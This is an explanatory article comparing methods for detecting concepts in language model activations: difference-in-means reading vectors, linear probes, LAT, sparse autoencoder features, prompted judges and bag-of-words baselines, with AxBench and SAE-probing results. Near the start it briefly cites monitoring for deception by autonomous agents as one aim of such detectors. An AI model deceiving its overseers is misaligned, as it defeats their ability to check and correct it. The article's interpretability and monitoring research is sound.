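# Detecting concepts in language model activations: how reading vectors compare with probes, sparse autoencoders and prompting

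## What is being compared when methods detect concepts in activations?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track what the text is about. Given a text and a concept, such as "harmful request" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", a concept detector returns a score for how strongly the concept is present. Some detectors compute the score from the model's internal numbers. Others use only the words of the text, or ask a language model in plain English whether the concept is present. Much of the practical interest is in monitoring. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists detecting hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous agents among the hoped-for uses of reading a model's internals. The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need, which is a large part of the reason for comparing them.

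### From text to activations

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

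A single text produces many activations. The 9B version of Google's open model Gemma 2 has 42 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 4,200 residual-stream activations, each a few thousand numbers long. Anyone building a detector has to choose which of these to use. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the right tokens depend on the concept. For example, the opening words of a model's reply ("Sure, here is", "Sorry, I cannot") tend to show whether it is complying with a request, yet many researchers read only the last token.

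*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, defines a concept detector as a function Ψ that takes one activation *h* and returns one number. Labels usually apply to whole texts, so a detector also needs a rule for combining token scores, such as taking the largest or the average.

### Difference in means

Several of the competing methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. A detector then needs only a vector *w* that points in that direction. It scores an activation *h* with the dot product *h* · *w*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the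 name "reading vector" for such a *w*.

Difference in means, or DiffMean, takes the most direct route to one. Collect activations from texts with the concept and from texts without it, average each group, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_i h_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_i h_i^-$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two texts with the concept have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two without it have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0), and dividing by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0). A new activation of (2, 7) scores 2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2. The second entry doesn't affect the score because the two groups have the same average there. Deciding whether the concept is present also requires choosing a threshold. The positive examples average 4 along this direction and the negative ones average 1, so a threshold halfway between them,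 at 2.5, would classify the new text as not containing the concept.

The procedure involves no training and takes little enough compute to run on demand. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a software agent investigating a model writes 25 pairs of sentences, each pair identical except for the word that carries the concept (a female and a male version, if the concept is gender). It subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's to get the reading vector, then scores its target by taking the dot product with that vector. The sentences are matched because any other systematic difference between the two groups, such as length, topic or tone, would also end up in the reading vector.

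### Linear probes and LAT

A linear probe also scores an activation by a dot product, but an optimiser chooses the direction. The probe converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)):

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts *w* and the offset *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled examples, where *y* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent:

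$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

For a positive example, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss. Wu and colleagues leave out *b* and give every token the label of its text, so even a "the" in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge counts as a positive example.

When an activation has more entries than there are training examples, some direction will nearly always separate the training set perfectly, even if it is unrelated to the concept. Von Rütte and colleagues added a penalty on large weights for this reason, but still found that logistic regression overfitted more than the other methods, although it also detected concepts best. More flexible classifiers may not help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression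 and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, difference in means did reasonably well, and a small neural network was less accurate than the top two.

A probe and DiffMean can find different directions in the same data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, variation in the unrelated feature affects the truth score. Logistic regression tilts its direction *w* to cancel this effect. The tilt helps it classify similar data but moves *w* away from the truth direction, which DiffMean keeps.

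Marks and Tegmark add the tilt to DiffMean directly by multiplying the difference vector by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. Σ records how the entries vary together within each group. In the example above, the entries vary equally and independently, so the correction changes nothing. If they instead rose and fell together within each group, with equal variances and a correlation of one half, the corrected direction would be proportional to (2, −1). A high second entry would then lower a text's score, because it would partly account for a high first entry. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds this corrected direction.

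Two detectors can therefore have similar accuracy but quite different directions. Marks and Tegmark trained a DiffMean detector and a logistic regression detector on statements about cities, then added each detector's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two detectors classified the Spanish vocabulary statements about equally well, but the DiffMean direction moved the model's output 77% of the way from false to true, while the logistic regression direction moved it 13%.

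Zou and colleagues proposed linear artificial tomography (LAT), which takes the differences between pairs of activations and uses their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the reading vector. They needed no labels to find this direction, but used a few labelled examples to decide which end of it means "more" of the concept and which layer to read.

### Sparse autoencoder features

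A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order of work. Training builds a dictionary of thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, before anyone has named a concept, and the user searches the dictionary afterwards. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

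Here σ stands for whichever nonlinearity the designer picks. In Gemma Scope, training minimises the squared error between *h* and its reconstruction plus a penalty on how many entries of *f* are not zero:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The penalty leaves only a few entries active for each token, and researchers hope that each entry will then stand for something a person can recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) penalises the total size of the entries instead of their number. The dictionary in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same encoder and decoder equations as Gemma Scope.

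Detecting a concept requires only one unit of the dictionary. The unit's score is σ(*h* · *w* + *b*), where *w* and *b* come from its part of the encoder, so an SAE feature is also a dot product with a direction, followed by a cut-off. For σ, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With the direction (1, 0), no offset and a threshold of 2.5, the activation (4, 1) would score 4, while (2, 7) and (1, 0) would both score 0, although DiffMean would still rank (2, 7) above (1, 0).

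Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of computation to train before anyone can use them to detect a concept. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Others can reuse these SAEs, but they still have to find the unit that matches their concept. They can search short descriptions of the units written by a language model, or they can run labelled examples through the SAE and keep the unit that separates them best. Wu and colleagues test both methods, calling the first SAE and the second SAE-A. SAE-A uses the same labels as a probe does, so it is unsupervised only in how the SAE was trained.

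### Detectors that read only the text

Another way to detect a concept is to give a language model the text and a description of the concept and ask for a verdict, which in AXBENCH is a rating from 0 to 2. This prompted judge requires no labelled examples and works through any public interface.

Such ratings are coarse. Zou and colleagues got a finer scale by giving the model seven phrases for degrees of truthfulness, assigning them evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and averaging the values, weighted by the probability the model gave each phrase.

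If the judge is the same model whose activations the other methods read, its verdict is the model's own answer. The comparison is then especially direct, because both detectors rely on the same model's processing of the text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares linear probes with the model's own answers on 500 test sentences for environmental, social and governance themes. It also includes concept vectors derived from a non-linear predictor, a newer way to find a direction.

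A bag-of-words baseline uses no language model. It counts how often each word occurs in a text and feeds the counts to a logistic regression. It ignores word order and context, so "bridge" in a dental record counts the same as "bridge" in a travel guide. If word counts separate the positive texts from the negative ones as well as activations do, a probe's high score on those texts is no evidence that it has picked up anything beyond vocabulary. Wu and colleagues include the baseline because texts written by language models have statistical quirks that a classifier can exploit using word counts alone.

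| Method | Labelled examples | Access to activations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | Yes | Two averages |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | A short training run |
| LAT | A few, for sign and layer | Yes | One principal component analysis |
| SAE feature | None to train; optional for choosing the unit | Yes | A dictionary trained on billions of tokens |
| Prompted judge | None | No | An extra model call for every text |
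| Bag of words | Yes | No | Almost nothing |

The need for access to activations rules out models that a company offers only through a text interface. For whoever runs the model, the activations are already computed whenever it processes a text, and a dot product adds very little computation.

### Scoring the detectors

Dot products, probabilities and ratings from 0 to 2 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. One way to compare the methods is to set a threshold for each and count the texts that score above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts with the concept that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without the concept that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but can't reduce it.

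Suppose a detector scores two positive texts 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts 0.5 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags one positive and no negatives, so its TPR is 1/2 and its FPR is 0. At 0.3, it flags both positives and one negative, so its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 1/2.

Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, AUROC, summarizes the detector in one number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained that this area is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The AUROC is the average over all pairs of one positive and one negative, where a pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The example has four such pairs. The positive score 0.9 is higher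 than both negative scores, 0.5 and 0.1, while the positive score 0.4 is higher only than 0.1, so the AUROC is 3/4. Chance gives 1/2 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits methods with very different outputs. It doesn't determine where to put the threshold, and it can make a detector for rare concepts look better than it is.

In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. Comparing all the pairs gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. Part of that gap comes from the coarse scale, which produces ties, and a prompted judge restricted to 0, 1 or 2 has the same problem. The standard error was 0.032, so for a single concept and a test set of about that size, a lead of one or two hundredths could easily be luck.

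### Comparisons before the shared benchmarks

Early studies mostly tested one or two methods on a single concept, usually truth. Von Rütte and colleagues attribute this choice largely to convenience. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, already existed, so researchers didn't have to label data themselves.

Zou and colleagues used it to compare LAT with prompting on three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. On average, LAT chose the right answer 57 to 61% of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. Prompting with the seven-phrase scale averaged 47%, and the standard method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, averaged 32%. LAT's lead over prompting varied between models. On the 13B model, prompting scored 50.3% and LAT scored between 49.6% and 54.2%.

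Marks and Tegmark also studied truth, but they tested whether probes work on new subject matter. They trained probes on statements about cities or the sizes of numbers and tested them on other sets of statements. Difference in means did worse than logistic regression on the 7B model and about as well on the 13B and 70B models. Prompting with worked examples did so poorly that they moved the results to an appendix.

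Von Rütte and colleagues compared detectors on a wider set of concepts than truth alone: truthfulness, appropriateness, humour, creativity and quality. They tested logistic regression, difference in means and principal component analysis (PCA) on the base and assistant versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each concept had 512 examples, half of them positive, with a quarter held back for testing. Logistic regression performed best overall. On appropriateness, which means complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, it reached about 90% accuracy in the later layers of Llama 2's assistant version and 85% in Mistral's. PCA performed worst, and its results declined as the researchers gave it more tokens.

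Those results have three limitations. The PCA detector was LAT without the prompt template and careful choice of token that Zou and colleagues relied on. Von Rütte and colleagues left these out so that all three methods would use the same activations, which is fair in one sense but tests LAT outside the conditions it was designed for. The examples of humour, creativity and quality were those with the most extreme scores in a large set of human ratings, which probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary conversation. With 128 test examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of two to three percentage points, if each conversation counts once.

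How well a concept could be detected also did little to predict a model's behaviour. Appropriateness could be detected nearly as well in the assistant version of Mistral as in that of Llama 2, yet Mistral complied with 89% of the test prompts and Llama 2 with 48%.

The study had no SAE feature and no bag-of-words baseline. It used a prompted judge to grade the text its steered models produced. Von Rütte and colleagues gave Mistral 16 worked examples and had it classify humour, creativity and quality. On 512 extreme examples of each, its accuracy was 92.4% for humour, 88.9% for quality and 81.8% for creativity, but they did not compare those figures with the probes' results. A year later, AXBENCH ran twelve detectors, including a prompted judge, on the same texts for 500 concepts.

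## Which methods won in AxBench?

Difference in means, a linear probe and a new method called ReFT-r1 had the highest average AUROCs, between 0.938 and 0.942. Prompting followed at 0.929. SAEs averaged 0.695 when using the unit whose description had supplied the concept, and 0.917 when using the unit that best separated labelled examples. Wu and colleagues generated all the texts with language models, and how they did so affects how much the ranking means.

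### From a feature label to a test set

Each concept in AxBench is a description of one of Gemma Scope's SAE units, taken from the website Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B version, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version. The concepts include debugging tools, biographical information about a person, and terms related to "root" in mathematical contexts.

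OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first assigns the last of these concepts, the one about "root", to one of three genres (text, code or mathematics), presumably mathematics. The pipeline then draws random instructions from a pool for that genre, and GPT-4o-mini answers each one while including the concept. For instance, an instruction to find the side of a square field might get an answer that emphasizes taking the square root of its area. The instruction and its answer, formatted as a chat, make one positive example. Each concept gets 72 positive examples for training and 36 for testing, and Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating a dataset at less than a cent per concept.

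Gemma itself writes the ordinary negatives, also 72 and 36, by answering instructions with no concept mentioned. AxBench reuses the same set for every concept to save money. About 70% of these instructions are text, 15% code and 15% mathematics, so a detector for "root" could do well just by recognising mathematics. It could also do well just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style, since Gemma wrote the negatives.

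Hard negatives appear only in the test set. To make them, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes answers that use them in a sense unrelated to the concept. For example, if the concept is mathematics, a hard negative could use the word "root" in a text about repotting a fig tree.

There are few hard negatives, however. *Retrieval is Enough* used ten of the AxBench concepts and lists 36 positives, 36 random negatives and only two to eight hard negatives for each. If a concept has five hard negatives, a detector that ranked every positive above every random negative, but was at chance on the hard ones, would have an AUROC of (36 × 1 + 5 × ½) / 41, or 0.94. The winners averaged about the same, but the average doesn't show whether they lost points on hard negatives or random ones.

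Wu and colleagues score each text by its highest token score. They then rescale each method's scores for each concept to between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the AUROC.

### The detection scores

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* is open to new entries, but its detection table still has only the twelve original methods. The table below also gives each method's average steering score where the leaderboard has one. The leaderboard labels these scores as win rates, but they are the original scores out of 2, so some of its entries exceed 1.

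| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean AUROC | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A (unit chosen with labels) | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
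| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 | – |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE (unit matched by description) | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 | – |
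| Input × gradient | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 | – |

Wu and colleagues compared the methods with paired t-tests, which use the difference between two methods' scores on each concept. DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly from one another at the 5% level, though ReFT-r1 had the highest score in the first three of the four columns. Prompting, SAE-A and the supervised steering vector were not far behind these three, and all of them scored significantly higher than LAT, the plain SAE and PCA.

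A gap of one or two hundredths is stronger evidence here than it would be for a single concept. Averaging over 500 independent concepts would shrink the standard error of 0.032 in Hanley and McNeil's example to about 0.0014. AxBench's concepts share their ordinary negatives, so they aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. A t-test also can't correct for a flaw that runs through all the data, such as positives and negatives having different authors.

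Bag-of-words, which only counts words, scored 0.914, just 0.028 below DiffMean. That is 94% of DiffMean's gain over the chance level of 0.5. Only the small remaining gap can be cited as evidence that activations contain more than vocabulary.

LAT and PCA did badly largely because of how AxBench applies them. PCA finds the direction along which the positive texts vary most, and that direction may be unrelated to what separates them from the negative texts. LAT pairs token activations at random, so many of the differences it analyses are unrelated to the concept. AxBench also leaves out LAT's original prompt template and choice of tokens, as von Rütte and colleagues did.

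The two lowest-ranked methods use gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to a classifier's output. Input × gradient was so far below chance that reversing the sign of its scores would have given 0.754, better than the plain SAE. Its scores evidently carried information about the concept, but they tended to be lower when the concept was present.

### When the concept is rare

In a balanced test, half of the texts contain the concept, but in ordinary use far fewer do. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negatives per concept, which lowered the share of positives to about 1%, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, and recall is another name for the true positive rate.

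Suppose a detector flags 32 of the 36 positives and 5% of the negatives. In a balanced test, it produces about two false positives, so its precision is 94% and its F1 is 0.91. With 3,636 negatives, it produces about 182, so its precision falls to 15% and its F1 to 0.26. Its AUROC would barely change, provided the added negatives resemble the original ones.

The plain SAE still did poorly on this test, even though a sparse unit gives most texts a score of exactly zero, which ought to keep false alarms down. The order of the methods didn't change much, though LAT and PCA did much worse. Wu and colleagues set each method's threshold at the value that maximised F1, so the test measures how well a detector could do with a well-chosen threshold, not how easily someone could find that threshold in practice.

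### Why labels raise the SAE score so much

Every concept in AxBench is the description of some SAE unit, so the dictionary always has a candidate. This favors SAEs less than it seems to, because GPT-4o-mini writes the test texts from the description alone, without any information about when the unit is active. If the description is wrong or too broad, the texts will express something the unit doesn't respond to.

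A unit can get a poor AUROC even if it is never active on a negative text. As an invented example, suppose the unit described as "root in mathematical contexts" is really active only on square-root signs. Texts about the roots of a polynomial would then score zero, just like the negatives, and each such tie counts as half. If the unit were active on 40% of the positives and none of the negatives, its AUROC would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.70, close to the plain SAE's average.

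The trained methods don't have this problem. They learn from 144 texts made in nearly the same way as the test texts, so they adapt to GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of the description. SAE-A uses the same training texts to pick the SAE unit with the highest AUROC. This raises the average AUROC on the test texts from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to DiffMean. Most of the plain SAE's deficit therefore came from poor matches between descriptions and units. The dictionary usually contained a unit that could separate the texts, although some selected units may have detected genre or style rather than the concept.

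A newer kind of dictionary gives similar results. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) sorts a stream of unlabelled activations into groups. Each activation joins the nearest existing group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. To detect a concept, Rumbelow follows the SAE-A rule and uses the 144 labelled texts only to choose a group, then scores tokens by their cosine similarity to that group's average activation. At layer 20 of the 2B model, a dictionary of 5,796 groups scored 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for both DiffMean and the probe. So on this test, using labels to choose a ready-made direction works nearly as well as using them to compute one. Building the dictionary also took only about a thousandth as many tokens as building the SAE.

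Rumbelow's coarsest dictionary had only 226 groups for 500 concepts, so more than half of the concepts must have shared a detector with another concept. It still averaged 0.889. Shared detectors can score this well because AxBench tests each concept against the common negatives and a few hard ones, but not against the positives for the other 499 concepts. For example, a detector for "root" that was active on all algebra could score very well.

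Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe concepts at the level of single tokens and miss more abstract ones. They offer SAE-A as a partial remedy and expect to add tasks as labelling improves. They also point out that there is no ground-truth list of features to check an SAE against. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which AxBench does not measure.

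### How ReFT-r1 combines detection and steering

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) trains one vector *w* both to separate texts by whether they contain a concept and to change the model's output. A probe is trained only for the first task, and a supervised steering vector, also in the table, only for the second. Steering adds this vector to every activation, and training adjusts it to make the model more likely to produce the positive answers.

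It begins with a detection score for each token:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The method then averages the *k* highest scores in the text and moves every activation along *w* by that amount:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

With *k* = 2 and token scores of 6, 4, 1 and 0, for example, every activation moves by 5*w*. The model continues its computation from the shifted activations, and training minimises

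$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\, h') \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

where *x* is the instruction and *y* the answer. The first term gets smaller as the shift makes the words of the answer more probable, so *w* has to be a direction that affects what the model writes. The second term is a penalty on the scores outside the top *k*, here λ × (1 + 0), and it keeps the detector quiet on most tokens. This suits the data better than the probe's token-by-token labels do, because ReFT-r1 needs only a few tokens in a positive text to score highly.

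On average, ReFT-r1 detected concepts no better than the simpler method of subtracting two means. Its advantage is in steering. The supervised steering vector's detection score of 0.912 is perhaps more surprising, since its training objective contains no detection term.

### A good detector can be a poor way to steer

AxBench tests steering by adding a multiple of each method's vector to the activations while Gemma answers everyday instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The probe, which scored 0.940 on detection, scored 0.098 on steering, the lowest of any method with a steering entry in the table. DiffMean detects equally well and scored 0.239, ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, and telling the model to include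 the concept scored 0.894. Choosing SAE units with labels greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A direction can therefore detect a concept very well without being one the model uses to produce it.

The covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark described accounts for part of this. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from plain difference in means (DiffMean) to a strongly corrected version. They compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text. Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, strongly corrected directions were best for detection, while directions closer to DiffMean were best for steering. The best detector had only 21–64% of DiffMean's steering effect for truthfulness,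 but steered about as well as DiffMean for sentiment. DiffMean detected these two concepts with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, against 0.96 to 0.98 for the best corrected direction, so its tie with the probe in AxBench may not hold elsewhere.

Hallucination is a more extreme case. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates fake from real cases perfectly, but the direction that steers the model towards refusing detects them with an AUROC of about 0.7. For output format, a single direction both detects and steers.

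SAE units show the same split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each unit an input score for how well it detects and an output score for how well it influences the model's output. Most units scored high on one or the other, and few on both. According to Stanford NLP, leaving out units with low output scores raised the SAE's steering score on the 9B model from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. The new score at layer 31 was higher than ReFT-r1's.

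Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the descriptions instead. They matched SAE units to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Steering with these units scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but below prompting. Some of the gain probably came from the tags being simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, since prompting also improved with the tags. Both studies weaken AxBench's case against SAEs as steering tools, but neither reran the detection test, in which the plain SAE scored 0.695.

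## Do sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mostly don't beat ordinary probes. AxBench detected each concept with a single SAE unit, but anyone with labelled examples can also train a probe on several units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). On average, these SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes trained on the activations, whether labels were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. Later studies have found some exceptions.

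### Why SAE features might have helped

An ordinary probe easily overfits when there are few labelled texts. If an SAE already has a unit that responds to basketball, a probe that reads only this unit has to learn just one weight and an offset. This should also help with unbalanced data, where an ordinary probe would have to learn thousands of weights from a handful of positives, and with noisy labels, because a probe with few weights is less able to fit the mistakes.

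The drawback is that an SAE loses information. It computes its units from the activation, so they can't contain anything about the concept that the activation lacks, and its imperfect reconstructions suggest they contain less. The study's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they expected SAE probes to lose when labels were plentiful and balanced. They hoped the head start would outweigh the lost information in harder conditions.

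### The tasks and the probes

The tasks come from existing datasets and include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a headline appeared on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. Texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The test sets average 1,945 examples, far more than AxBench has per concept. The tasks overlap, though, and three involve identifying which time zone an American place is in. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, sorts the 113 tasks into 60 families of concepts.

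In the main experiments, each probe reads only the activation of the last token, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues run the training activations through a Gemma Scope SAE and give each unit *i* a score:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{j \in +} f_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{j \in -} f_{j,i}\right|$$

Here *f* is the SAE's list of unit activations, and the sums run over the positive and negative examples. This is difference in means again, applied to the SAE's unit activations instead of the model's activations. A unit that averages 3.0 on basketball players and 0.2 on other athletes scores 2.8, while a unit that averages 5.0 on both groups scores 0. The *k* units with the highest scores become the inputs to a logistic regression whose penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero.

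The score doesn't account for how much a unit varies within each group, so a strongly active but erratic unit can rank above a less active but more reliable one. But when *k* is 16 or 128, the selected units will often include the reliable one too.

The study compares SAE probes with five methods that read the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after PCA has reduced the number of inputs
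- *k*-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The study chooses from ten settings for each method. It doesn't include DiffMean, a prompted judge or a bag-of-words baseline, so it compares SAE features only with trained probes.

In a preliminary search over Gemma Scope's SAEs, probes improved as *k* grew and worked better on SAEs that keep more units active per token, contrary to the hope that sparsity would help. The number of units in the dictionary hardly mattered.

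### The "quiver of arrows" test

With so many SAEs available, it would be easy to find one that beats the baselines on some test set by luck. If someone tries six SAE probes and reports whichever has the highest test score, that score will tend to be higher than the probe deserves. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by imitating a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They think of the available methods as arrows in a quiver and ask whether adding SAE probes improves it:

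1. Train the five baselines and score each on validation data, which is separate from both the training and test sets.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, again pick the method with the highest validation AUROC, and record its test AUROC.
4. Subtract the test score in step 2 from the one in step 3.

Suppose a practitioner chooses between probes using only their validation scores. The best baseline, logistic regression, scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on the test set. An SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation data, so the practitioner switches to it, but it scores only 0.89 on the test set. Access to SAEs has lowered the test score by 0.01. If the SAE probe had scored 0.90 on validation data, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression, and access to SAEs would not have changed the test score.

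When there isn't much data, the researchers use cross-validation, which rotates the examples held out from training. With three or fewer examples, they have to choose using the training data itself.

Some choices in the setup favor each side. The researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favors the baselines. They chose the SAEs and values of *k* partly from test scores under standard conditions, which favors SAEs. Entering several SAE probes also makes it more likely that one is selected for a lucky validation score and then does worse on test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and report that SAE probes still trail in a direct comparison of the best SAE probe with the best baseline.

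### Results in each condition

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Quiver | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slight average loss |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
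| Distribution shift | Eight altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, ordinary probes often left little room for improvement. In the paper's detailed results for 46 of the tasks, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.99 or higher on 21. The harder conditions are therefore more informative. There, validation selected SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks in each of the quiver experiments, but they still didn't raise the average.

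The comparison favored SAE probes even more when training sets were smallest. With only a few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favor of SAE probes. The test at these sizes therefore mostly measures the effect of using SAE probes by default. Again, there was no average improvement, even though a ready-made dictionary should have been most useful with so few examples.

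The quiver doesn't work when labels are noisy or the test texts differ from the training texts, because the validation data no longer resembles the test data. For these cases, the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. With noisy labels, the SAE probe won on many tasks but fell behind as the share of wrong labels grew. Based on the argument about few weights, we would expect the opposite.

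The distribution-shift data included texts translated into other languages, names with altered spellings, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of two standard language tests. In one task, a single SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. The unit responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one, so a probe that relied on it had the same limitation.

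Irrelevant units were a smaller problem. The researchers had one language model describe the top eight units for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant unit raised AUROC under shift by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third. The descriptions were also a poor guide to how well a unit would perform. For "living room", the unit ranked last, which was described as being about laboratory equipment, did better on French than any of the other seven.

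The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another team. SAE probes didn't help with standard, scarce, unbalanced or noisy data, though they did clearly better on a few individual tasks. The researchers did not repeat the distribution-shift test on this model.

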